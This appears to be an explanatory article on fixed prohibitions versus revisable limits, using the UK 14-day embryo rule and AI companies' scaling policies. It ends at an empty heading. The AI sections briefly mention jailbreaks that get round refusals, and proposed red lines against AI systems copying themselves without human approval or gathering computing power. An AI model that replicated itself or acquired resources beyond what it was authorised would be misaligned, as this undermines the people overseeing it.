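# Fixed Red Lines, Revisable Limits and Claims of Inevitability in Biotechnology and AI Governance

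## What red lines, revisable thresholds and claims of inevitability are

Governments, scientific bodies and companies limit dangerous technologies in two main ways. They ban some things outright, intending the ban to hold whatever researchers later learn, and they set other limits that they expect to revise as knowledge grows. British embryo law and an American AI company's safety policy show the contrast.

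In the United Kingdom nobody may keep or use a human embryo without a licence. Under section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence can authorise keeping or using one after the primitive streak appears. The streak is the band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. The section treats it as having appeared by the end of the 14-day period beginning on the day the egg and sperm mix, not counting any time the embryo spends in storage. The regulator therefore cannot license a scientist to continue to day 15, however good the reason.

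Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, follows a different kind of rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model (such as helping to make biological weapons) that trigger stronger safeguards. Under the October 2024 version, reaching certain thresholds required the company to adopt stricter security and deployment measures (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier text of the policy allowed it to deploy a model past the threshold once it had put those measures in place and run a follow-up assessment. Anthropic expected its models to cross the thresholds and set out in advance what it would do when they did. It also expected to revise the thresholds. It published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026 and calls it a "living document".

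Parliament can amend any Act, so the embryo limit can be changed too. The limits differ in what their makers intended and in whether they have a built-in way to be changed.

### The main terms

A red line, also called a bright line or a fixed prohibition, is a ban on an act, use or capability that its makers intend to uphold without weighing each case. Under the 1990 Act, for example, no licence can authorise anyone to place a human embryo in an animal, which is an even starker red line than the 14-day limit.

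A revisable threshold, or evolving threshold, is a limit that its makers expect to move as evidence changes, ideally by a procedure they set out beforehand. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

A moratorium is a temporary halt that ends on a date, on a condition or by a further decision. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an international organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, describes it as a pause that gives people time to debate a technology's effects and find out whether safeguards work. It gives the example of large technology companies that, after public appeals, pledged to stop selling certain biometric tools until the United States introduced dedicated regulation. A halt that waits for a law can last as long as a ban if the legislature never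 acts. The three-year moratorium that Indian campaigners sought on government use of facial recognition, by contrast, would have expired automatically.

A review clause specifies who must reconsider a limit, when, and on what evidence. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards, which specifies who will do the review and when, but not what evidence it will use. Section 3 of the 1990 Act has no review clause, so the 14-day limit stands until somebody persuades Parliament to reconsider it.

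The burden of proof is the duty to show that an activity is safe, or that it is dangerous, before a limit changes. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, must prove that the probability of failure is extraordinarily low before the plant may run. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by civil-society contributors on the AI policy site of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), argues that AI developers should likewise have to prove that their systems will stay behind a red line once regulators have defined it precisely enough. It says that developers of today's large language models, which produce text by imitating human writing, probably cannot do this.

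That answer shows why it matters who carries the burden of proof, since that side loses when neither can prove its case. With facial recognition, the burden often falls on critics because they find out too late to argue against a deployment before it happens. ARTICLE 19 reports that campaigners in countries from the UK to India tend to learn of a deployment afterwards, sometimes from the newspapers, and must then argue for removing a system that is already running.

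### The parts of a limit

Anyone applying a rule such as "no weapons of mass destruction" has to settle four things: the principle, the technical definition (which substances or test scores count), the date the limit starts or lapses, and the body that may change it. Each of these can be fixed or revisable, regardless of the others.

Even a red line that almost nobody disputes can be hard to define. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" resists clear definition, because what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. A chatbot may give a trained chemist and a schoolchild the same answer, which perhaps only the chemist can use.

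Russell and his colleagues want a red line to apply consistently "across contexts, geographies and times", but they also want regulatory frameworks flexible enough to adapt to new risks. These aims conflict if a limit is treated as a single unit, but they are quite compatible if its principle stays fixed while its definition can be revised. The OECD article offers a method for revising the definition. Policymakers and experts identify behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then work through cases to narrow the grey area in between. This method suits some subjects better than others. An AI system copying itself without human approval is fairly easy to identify, but "power-seeking" is much vaguer, because a system that gathers more computing power to finish a harmless task might or might not count.

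Whether a ban has any effect can also depend on its definitions. Several American cities, beginning with San Francisco in 2019, banned their own departments from using facial recognition. ARTICLE 19 found that the bans differ in scope, and that some specify whether they cover donated technology or only purchases. Where a ban covers only purchases, a city can legally accept the software as a gift.

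Anthropic can rewrite its own thresholds, but the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates embryo research in the UK, can only recommend a new limit. Parliament would have to change the law. Under the 1990 Act as originally passed, ministers can make regulations, without a new Act, that add circumstances in which nobody can keep or use an embryo. They cannot use regulations to lift the limit at the primitive streak, so making the rule stricter is easier than relaxing it.

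People arguing over limits often confuse a change of definition with a change of principle. Adding a newly invented nerve agent to a list of banned chemicals changes the definition of what is banned, but letting a government keep a small stock of nerve agent for emergencies changes the principle, even if the list stays the same.

Real cases are less tidy, as the embryo limit shows. The HFEA has recommended a longer limit, which BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* gives as 28 days. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said that the "special status" of the human embryo would remain a guiding principle. Danielle Hamm directs the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology. When she announced a review of the rule, she similarly said that the fundamental ethical considerations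 may be largely the same as in 1990, but that the science and social norms have changed. On this account, a 28-day limit would be a new definition under the same principle.

But the 1990 Act prohibits research once the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest. A 28-day limit would have to drop the streak as the stopping point, and anyone who regarded the streak as the moral boundary would reasonably call that a change of principle. Whether it is one therefore depends on how the principle is stated. The limit could move to 28 days under the principle that the embryo deserves special protection, but not under the principle that research must stop once the body's axis begins to form.

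The direction of a revision also matters. Moving from 14 days to 28 would loosen the embryo limit. In March 2025 Anthropic tightened its policy by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. That May it loosened a security standard by widening the category of insiders the standard did not have to protect against. Exemptions also loosen a limit, while leaving the main rule unchanged. Some of the American city bans exempt criminal investigations, which ARTICLE 19 regards as among the uses most dangerous to human rights because they can lead to arrest and detention. Some cities later reversed their bans.

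### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Limits differ in what they apply to. A limit on uses constrains what people do with a system. A limit on behaviours constrains what the system does, whoever instructs it. A limit on capabilities applies to what the system could do, whether or not it ever does it.

Use limits, behavioural limits and capability limits would restrict surveillance in different ways. A use limit might forbid a city from using AI cameras for mass surveillance of public spaces, even though the software could still do it. A behavioural limit would forbid an AI agent (a program that acts on its own to complete a task) from ever tracking the neighbours' movements, even if its owner has told it to keep the house secure. A capability limit would apply to any system able to do such tracking, even if it had never done so.

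Limits on uses, behaviours and capabilities are enforced differently. The World Economic Forum group expects regulators to enforce limits on uses mostly after the fact, by punishing violators as they would for other human conduct, and limits on behaviours partly in advance, through design requirements. Limits on capabilities are harder to enforce because an unused ability leaves no victim or incident to investigate, so someone has to test for it. A model that refuses every question about pathogens obeys a behavioural limit but may still exceed a capability threshold. This matters because people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals.

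"No self-replication" can limit what AI systems do or what they are capable of doing. The World Economic Forum group's version is that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) list possible red lines without endorsing any of them, including a ban on developing or deploying systems *capable* of replicating without explicit human authorisation. A system that could copy itself but never has would comply with the Forum group's rule, but developing or deploying it would break the one on the campaign's list. The organisers put their version under "behaviors", which they describe as what AI systems "can do", so the label does not settle which kind of limit they mean.

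Biology has the same division between having a capability and using it. The HFEA notes that researchers are increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days. British law allows them to have this ability but not to use it on a human embryo past the 14-day limit.

Capability thresholds need not concern a single model. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article whose byline Zinner shares with a bot, reports that Anthropic said in a share-offering document of 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based partly on its overall rate of progress and partly on a forecast of future models.

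### Two uses of the phrase "red line"

Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call campaign during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its organisers define AI red lines as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". This strict sense is one current usage of the term.

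Other people use "red line" for thresholds that trigger action, and the organisers sometimes do too. They count the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as red lines that companies have begun to put into practice. They also cite a pledge that leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under this pledge, a company that mitigates the risk well enough may carry on, which a ban that holds in all circumstances would not allow.

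The organisers quote an OpenAI rule that falls somewhere between these categories. It requires the company to halt further development of models above a critical level of cyber-attack ability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The rule therefore sets a capability threshold that starts a moratorium, and OpenAI itself judges whether the condition for ending the moratorium has been met.

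Because the term is used loosely, two governments could both endorse "red lines for AI" when one means that nobody may ever build a certain kind of system and the other means that anybody may build it after passing an audit.

### Inevitability claims

An inevitability claim is the assertion that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides, used as a reason to stop asking whether it should. If it will come anyway, a fixed ban looks futile, and only the conditions of its arrival seem open to discussion.

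A claim of inevitability favours revisable thresholds before anyone has compared them with red lines on their merits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to making such a claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argues that in a world where many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. Only "infeasible" is a claim about inevitability, since "undesirable" is a judgement about the benefits and drawbacks of a pause, which a reader can accept or reject even if a pause turns out to be possible.

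Amodei treats the outcome of AI as open, writing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, and that the industry should slow down. He also wants laws that set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Someone who believes a technology is coming can still argue about its pace, and a limit on pace can be as firm as any other.

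Advocates of prohibition sometimes make claims of inevitability too. The OECD article, which argues for binding red lines, ends by declaring that the question is "no longer if" the world needs them, only how quickly it can turn the momentum into enforceable standards. This treats a ban as already on its way and leaves no room to ask whether it is wise.

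## The arguments for fixed prohibitions and for limits that change

Lawyers, economists and a nuclear strategist have compared the merits of fixed and revisable limits, mostly with traffic laws, gun control and atomic bombs in mind. Much of their reasoning also applies to embryos and AI models because it concerns how people behave around limits of any kind.

### Following a rule where it fits badly

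Any rule that covers a whole class of cases will get some of them wrong. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal theorist Frederick Schauer (1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive.

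Suppose the minimum driving age is sixteen and an official meets a very mature fifteen-year-old. He can treat the age as a rule of thumb and let her drive, since the reason for the rule does not apply to her, or he can refuse because she is not sixteen. Schauer holds that only the official who refuses is following a rule. A generalisation becomes a rule when people follow it even where it seems to give the wrong answer. By this test the 14-day limit is a rule, since the HFEA can make no exceptions to it.

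Schauer's main reason for wanting officials to behave this way is that they make mistakes too. He imagines a police officer who wants to tap a suspect's phone without the court order that the law requires outside a few listed emergencies. The officer may be right that the tap would prevent serious crimes and harm nobody else. But if every officer could act on such a judgement, many would judge badly. Schauer compares procedures by their total errors, so he prefers one that leads to six mistakes in a thousand to one that leads to ten, even if somebody on the spot could have caught one of the six.

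He also argues that some decisions belong to particular people regardless of who would decide best. The US Constitution sets the minimum age for senators at thirty. If Congress concluded that thirty-five now better matched the founders' idea of maturity, it might be correct, but most Americans would still say that it had no right to change the number.

The person who wants to break a rule and the person who wrote it can both be reasoning well, which Schauer calls the asymmetry of authority. For example, a researcher may be right that one more week of embryo culture would help patients, and a legislature may still be right to stop all researchers from acting on such beliefs.

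The error argument rests on a comparison, so it can also count against rules. Schauer says that he is "emphatically not claiming that rules are always good things to have", and he thinks their merit varies with the institution, the country and the era. In *Rules and Reversibility*, Gillette traces much of a rule's value to probability. Lawmakers adopt a rule because they believe it will give the desired result in a substantial majority of cases. If the mix of cases changes, the rule can start giving the wrong result most of the time, and officials who apply it faithfully may have no reason to notice.

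American courts do something in between. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court enforced a statute requiring papers to be filed "before December 31" against people who had filed on December 31, although the wording was plainly a drafting mistake. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim, although the victim's valid will named him. Schauer concludes that American law gives rules presumptive force, so an exceptionally strong reason can displace them but an ordinary good one cannot. He adds that a society may need to allow such exceptions, because people will not tolerate every absurd result for the sake of consistency.

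### Lines that rivals can see

Rival states, unlike Schauer's officials, do not answer to a common authority, and a fixed line can help them in a different way. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Thomas Schelling (2005) considered why no government had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals.

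The weapons' destructive power cannot fully explain why the line between conventional and nuclear weapons held. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, engineers could build nuclear weapons with a smaller explosive yield than the largest conventional bombs. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had already called the line a "false distinction" and wanted to break it down, but it held. Schelling describes its defenders' argument that once an army uses one small nuclear weapon, there is no obvious place to stop before using one that destroys a city. The defenders called the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a firebreak. They opposed the neutron bomb, which kills by radiation with comparatively little blast, because commanders would be tempted to use it where other nuclear weapons were off limits.

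Rivals can keep to such a line without a treaty or even a conversation. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese air raids started from North Korea, so Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. In an earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling had asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither answer was better in itself, but each stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice it. "No nuclear weapons" stands out in the same way, but "no nuclear weapons above five kilotons" would not.

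A line also grows stronger the longer people keep it. When President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used nuclear weapons against another for "19 peril-filled years", Schelling took this to describe an investment that any new use would waste. A threshold that moves every few years has less chance to build up this value.

But a conspicuous line can be in the wrong place. In the 1970s somebody proposed generating clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, and Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the idea without argument. They may have been right, but their reaction suggests they would have dismissed a good idea the same way.

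It is also hard to know how much the line against using nuclear weapons has helped prevent their use. Schelling allows that luck may have played a part, and he says that fear of retaliation kept the Americans and Soviets from attacking each other. Wars against countries without nuclear weapons are better evidence for the taboo. The Soviets, for example, lost their war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. Schelling also concedes that determined officials can weaken such a line. Dulles apparently saw the siege of French forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly as a chance to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable.

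Nuclear explosions are also hard to hide. A laboratory that keeps an embryo to day 15, or a company that trains an AI model past a capability threshold, may leave no outward sign. Even if rivals in those fields agreed on a conspicuous line, they might still need inspectors to know whether anyone had crossed it.

### How one step makes the next easier

Dulles's hopes for Dien Bien Phu rested on the idea that using a weapon once makes it easier to use again. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Eugene Volokh (2003) explains how this can happen. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like, A, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about a decision you oppose, B. A need not logically require B, and the change from A to B need not be gradual.

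His main example is the fear that gun registration (A) will lead to gun confiscation (B). Registration might teach people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants. It might pass because it seems too small to fight over, and other small changes might follow. Passing it might give gun-control campaigners momentum. If registering is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and gun owners will have fewer votes. Registration also makes confiscation cheaper, since the government would know which homes to search, and it might give police legal grounds to search them. Volokh finds only these last two routes fairly plausible in this case.

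The cost route applies to laboratories too. Once scientists have the equipment and skill to keep embryos for 28 days, keeping them for 35 costs less than it did before. Complicated limits are also hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of the article, gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test so hard to apply. Officials may likewise tire of applying a finely graded threshold and replace it with a simpler one.

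Volokh thinks the question to ask about a slippery slope is whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between the first step and the feared later one, not whether a sensible person can tell them apart, as critics of slippery-slope arguments usually reply. Biologists have relied on such lines too. *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* (Evans, 2021) treats the divide between editing body cells and editing cells that pass to descendants as a barrier on a slope.

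But the claim that one step will lead to another still needs evidence. *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, a review of the embryo debate, reports that philosophers widely criticise the claim that embryo research will lead to research on foetuses and newborns, because its proponents offer little empirical support. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* adds that moving a limit once does not prove that a slope exists. Even *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article that takes such slopes seriously, claims only that one step makes the next more likely, and the next step may still be unlikely. Volokh accepts that slope objections cannot always be decisive, because every search power and restriction on speech is a first step towards something worse, and societies need some of them.

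Fear of a slippery slope can also block a policy that many people agree is good, because a few swing voters worry that it will lead to something worse. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. One of his remedies is a firm limit further down the slope. If a constitution protects the right to own a gun, a gun owner can vote for registration with less fear of confiscation. A red line in one place can therefore make people more willing to accept revisable limits elsewhere. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* notes that people have often cited the 14-day limit as a safety net against slippery slopes. For that reason, moving it might do more harm than moving a limit nobody had relied on.

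### Binding oneself in advance

People who expect to give in to temptation later can make giving in harder now. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster uses Homer's story of Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore him if he asks for release. Schelling reports that defenders of the nuclear taboo sometimes compared it to a recovering alcoholic refusing "one little drink". Schauer also thinks a decision-maker can reasonably give up the power to judge each case because she fears she will underestimate how often she is wrong.

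Legislators have a reason to set limits early, because few people have a personal stake in a technology before it earns money. Later, companies and investors want to sell it, researchers have built careers on it, and patients may be waiting for it. These groups are likely to ask for the limit to be loosened.

The main difficulty with precommitment is that many people who later ask to change a limit will have better evidence than the legislators who set it. Precommitment helps if later judgement will be worse than present judgement and does harm if it will be better. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would mislead him, whereas the members of Parliament who voted for the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1990 could not know whether a later request to extend it would come from better science or better lobbying, and it could easily come from both.

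Not every institution can bind itself to a limit. Parliament can always amend its own Acts, so it can only make change slow and public, as it did in 1990 by leaving ministers no power to relax the embryo limit themselves. A company that writes, applies and revises its own safety policy is less tightly bound. Schauer argues that rules have little or no role where one decision-maker makes every decision, since whoever wants an exception can simply write one. He had philosophers' imaginary decision-makers in mind, whereas a real company has employees, customers and critics who can embarrass it for rewriting its rules but cannot stop it from doing so.

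### Settling the content before or after

A limit is worth keeping only if it was set sensibly, and setting it takes money and effort. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of legal commands, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator settles afterwards. "Do not drive above 55 miles per hour" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard.

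Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must find out in advance which speed is dangerous. Standards take more work to apply, because every driver has to guess what a court would call safe, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and every court has to work it out again. Rules therefore suit conduct that many people repeat, such as driving, because lawmakers do the work once for everyone. Standards suit rare or varied conduct, where lawmakers writing rules would spend effort on cases that never arise. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because they can more easily find out beforehand what it requires.

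By this reckoning, standards seem to suit advanced AI and embryo research, since few organisations do either and each project differs. But a standard is applied after the act. If a laboratory releases a dangerous organism, a court can find that it acted unreasonably and order compensation for victims, which may deter others, but the court cannot recall the organism. Standards also give leeway to a company that knows its own risks better than the regulator does.

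A revisable threshold is meant to avoid both problems. Its makers decide what it says before anyone acts, as with a rule, and update it as knowledge improves. The drawbacks are the repeated work of rewriting it and, if the threshold is numerical, the incentive to stay just below the number.

Leaving a rule unchanged also has drawbacks, which grow as conditions change from those its drafters knew. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases worth more than twenty dollars. That was a meaningful sum when the states ratified the provision in 1791, but the threshold now excludes almost no cases. DeCew, reviewing a book by Schauer, gives the drinking age of 21 as a similar misfit, because some people over 21 cannot drink responsibly. She reports Schauer's view that a misfit does not make a rule defective but does raise the question of whether to keep or revise the rule.

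Schauer's point about error still applies to whoever answers that question. Rule-makers can compromise by writing exceptions into the rule, as with the listed emergencies in which American police may start a wiretap without a court order. This makes the rule fit better without letting the person on the spot decide when it applies.

### Learning and Collingridge's dilemma

Limits that can be revised are useful because people learn. In decision theory, information has value only if some possible result would change what you do. If a government would keep a ban whatever safety tests showed, even well-run tests would have no value to it as a guide to that decision.

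Some writers want institutions to expect such changes of mind. *Political philosophy of experimentation* describes the philosopher Gilbert Hottois's proposal for bioethics committees that represent many perspectives and treat all their decisions as provisional. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) doubt that either an international moratorium or ordinary law on heritable changes to human DNA would achieve its aims. They prefer an "informed adaptive consensus" that scientists, clinicians and others in the field would develop together.

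One worry is that scientists may learn how to do something before anyone knows whether it is wise. Being able to grow an embryo for longer does little to settle whether anyone should. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* therefore calls technical feasibility and the promise of new knowledge necessary but apparently not sufficient for reconsidering the 14-day limit, and asks that the discussion include people other than scientists.

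David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can then foresee its harms well enough to know which change to make. By the time the harms are clear, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that considered dust from untarred roads the motor car's most serious problem. The commission could not have legislated sensibly for motorway traffic or suburbs, and by the time those arrived, millions of people needed their cars.

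Both sides can use Collingridge's dilemma. Supporters of red lines can argue that a prohibition is easy to impose only early on, so governments should act before they are sure. Supporters of revision can answer that an early prohibition is likely to target the wrong risk. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. This seems to favor starting strict, since a legislature can lift a ban more easily than it can close an industry.

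Bans also gain defenders and become hard to change, as the 14-day limit on embryo research has been since 1990. A complete ban can prevent researchers from producing the evidence that would justify lifting it. They may still learn from animals, computer models or countries without the ban, and restraint can delay a technology long enough for that work to happen. How much they can learn without doing what is banned varies greatly between fields, and this probably matters more to the choice of whether to start strict than any general preference for caution.

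### An illustrative example

A small calculation shows how these arguments trade off. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real technology.

Suppose an activity has a 0.8 probability of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 0.2 probability of being unsafe and doing harm of 100. A ban yields 0. Free permission yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so if these were the only options, the ban would be better even though the activity is probably safe.

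Now suppose that regulators can test the activity and lift the limit only if it passes. The test passes 90% of safe cases and 10% of unsafe ones. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 and the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, so testing has an expected net benefit of 5.2, which is better than the ban. The gain comes entirely from learning, because a pass lowers the chance that the activity is unsafe from 20% to just under 3%.

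This assumes that regulators obey the test. Let q be the probability that they lift the limit under pressure, whatever the test shows. Revision then yields

(1 − q) × 5.2 + q × (−12) = 5.2 − 17.2q,

which is above zero only while q is below about 0.30. If regulators give in more often than that, the ban is better, even though the test works and most activities are safe. This is the case for precommitment in numerical form.

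If the harm is 500 instead of 100, honest testing yields 7.2 − 10 = −2.8, so the ban is better even without pressure.

| Policy | Harm of 100 | Harm of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Free permission | −12 | −92 |
| Permission after a test, always obeyed | 5.2 | −2.8 |
| Permission after a test, but lifted regardless half the time | −3.4 | −47.4 |

The choice therefore depends on the size of the harm, the quality of the test and the independence of whoever revises the limit. With the original test and no pressure, revision beats the ban if the harm is below 360. If the harm is 100, revision without pressure beats the ban as long as the test passes fewer than 36% of unsafe cases. With a better test, revision can beat the ban even at a harm of 500. If the test passes only 1% of unsafe cases, honest revision yields 6.2 at that harm. But the regulators must then be far more independent,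 because revision beats the ban only while q is below about 0.06.

Pressure to keep a limit does less harm than pressure to lift it. If regulators refuse to lift the limit regardless of the test result, the outcome is 0, the same as under a ban. They may lose the gain from testing, but they do no worse than the ban.

The example favors the ban by assuming that it always holds. Legislatures repeal bans, and some American cities that banned facial recognition later reversed the decision. If the ban has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing into free permission, it yields −1.2, and with a harm of 100 revision does better until q reaches about 0.37. A fair comparison allows for either limit failing under pressure, and a ban is the better choice only if it is harder to change.

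### What the example leaves out

A cost-benefit calculation treats harm as a quantity that benefits can offset, so ten successes worth 10 each cancel one disaster of 100. If the harm is irreversible, as when an engineered organism spreads through the wild, nobody gets the later successes. Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable, because a government can permit next year what it forbids today but cannot undo a release. This supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban, which gives up the chance to use what people learn while they wait. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example to a patient who dies before a treatment arrives. The Connected Ideas Project's *Zones of Proportionality*, a newsletter essay on technology policy, reserves its strictest controls for harms that are both severe and hard to reverse. It would relax those controls as containment improves, which assumes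 that someone can judge whether a harm is reversible before it happens.

Some people object to an activity because they think it wrong, however safe it is. For someone who believes that an embryo past a certain stage should never be a research material, the 0.8 and the 0.2 are irrelevant, and no test result could make the activity acceptable. The case for a red line is much simpler for those who share that belief. Even so, Schauer's reasoning about error can affect how widely to draw the line. He imagines people who think all torture wrong except the torture of torturers. They might still ban all torture, because officials would apply the exception to the wrong people.

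Finally, the example treats each decision as separate, but changing one limit can affect how much people trust the next. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* warns that changing a limit people have cited as a safeguard might undermine public confidence that regulators can hold any boundary. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* warns that if the limit is not changed, people may stop regarding the rule as fit for purpose, and the world could lose one of its better examples of international agreement on research. The way a limit is changed may affect trust as much as whether it is changed. The United Kingdom and the United States adopted the 14-day limit after extensive public engagement, and *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* recommends a comparable process for any change.

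## Embryo research and the 14-day rule

The 14-day limit on embryo research has been British law since 1990, but scientists could not grow embryos for close to 14 days until 2016. Before then, nobody had a practical reason to change the limit.

### How 14 days became the limit

The 14-day limit came from the United States. In 1979 an Ethics Advisory Board commissioned by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare endorsed research on embryos fertilised outside the body, provided it stopped at 14 days, when an embryo in the womb would normally have finished implanting. Genetic Literacy Project's *Time to amend human embryo research '14-day rule'* describes this as a compromise between scientists and social conservatives.

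Federal regulations required such a board to approve any government-funded project on embryos in the laboratory. Kheriaty recounts in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that the board's charter expired before it had approved a single project. Nobody appointed a new board, and the requirement stayed in force until Congress repealed it in 1993, so it worked as a moratorium for over a decade. In 1996 Congress attached the Dickey Amendment to a spending bill, barring federal money for research that destroys embryos. The amendment lapses unless Congress renews it each year, which on paper makes it among the most easily revised limits in this field, but Congress has renewed it every year for thirty years. It covers only federal money, though, and privately funded American scientists have kept to 14 days because of professional guidelines.

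In Britain the limit came from a committee that the government set up under the philosopher Mary Warnock after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978. The committee, which reported in 1984, asked how people ought to treat an embryo and declined to say when one becomes a person. According to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*, it relied largely on the embryologist Anne McLaren for the biology.

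McLaren's advice concerned the primitive streak, which marks the start of gastrulation, when a single layer of cells rearranges itself into three that go on to form different organs. Before the streak appears, an embryo can still split into identical twins. Some people therefore treat the streak as the point at which an individual begins, because it is hard to maintain that an embryo is already one person if it may yet become two. One objection is that a flatworm can be cut into two living worms, yet it is a single worm until it is cut. *Human Blastoid*, a review of embryo models, notes that biologists still debate the exact boundary.

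The committee knew that development is continuous and wrote in its report that no part of the process matters more than another, but it thought a precise decision was needed to calm public anxiety. Other bodies had suggested different limits, including the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which proposed 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. The committee judged that the primitive streak appeared at about day 15 and set the limit a little earlier.

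Warnock later conceded that the number was in a sense arbitrary, though the committee had not chosen it at random. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her reason for wanting a number: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". Embryos develop at slightly different speeds, and finding a primitive streak requires a microscope, whereas an inspector can check a date in a logbook.

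Parliament put both markers, the 14-day limit and the appearance of the primitive streak, into the 1990 Act. Anyone who keeps an embryo growing past day 14 risks up to ten years in prison, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). The Act also lists the purposes for which the regulator may license research, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. Ministers amended that list by regulation in 2001, but they could not have changed the 14-day limit that way.

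Many other countries adopted the 14-day limit. South Africa's health minister, for example, may permit research only on zygotes "not more than 14 days old". Germany and Russia allowed no embryo research.

### What changed in 2016

For 25 years the limit barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. Around day six or seven an embryo starts to burrow into the lining of the womb, and nobody could reproduce this in a dish. The law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research* says that growing an embryo past day 14 was "purely imaginary" to the people who drafted the Act. Chinese scientists who edited the genes of non-viable embryos in 2015 took care to destroy them before day 14, but they gave up little by doing so.

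Meanwhile, the rule permitted a great deal of research. The Nuffield Council cites an estimate that patients in the UK donated over 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019.

In 2016, groups at the Rockefeller University and Cambridge reported that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days. They let the embryos attach to the surface of a dish, as they would to the womb, and supplied nutrients in place of a mother's tissue. The embryos continued to organise themselves into the cell types expected at that age. The researchers then destroyed them to stay within the 14-day limit, the first time scientists had stopped because of the rule when the embryos might have kept developing.

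The 14-day rule probably also discourages work that would end well before day 14. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British charity that supports embryo research, says that researchers avoid projects that come near the limit because permission and funding are harder to get. She is an advocate and PET offers no figures, but this effect is to be expected when a miscount can lead to prison.

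The Nuffield Council commissioned reviews of the research and found no study in which anyone had grown human embryos past 14 days, even in the few countries where it might be legal. Supporters of a longer limit often say that scientists can already do this, but the evidence doesn't show it. The embryos grown in 2016 did not develop normally in every respect. Other scientists have since grown monkey embryos to about day 27, but not reliably, and the same methods may not work on human embryos. So the rule is certainly stopping experiments, but nobody knows how far they would get without it.

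### Proposals for 28 days, and what legislatures did

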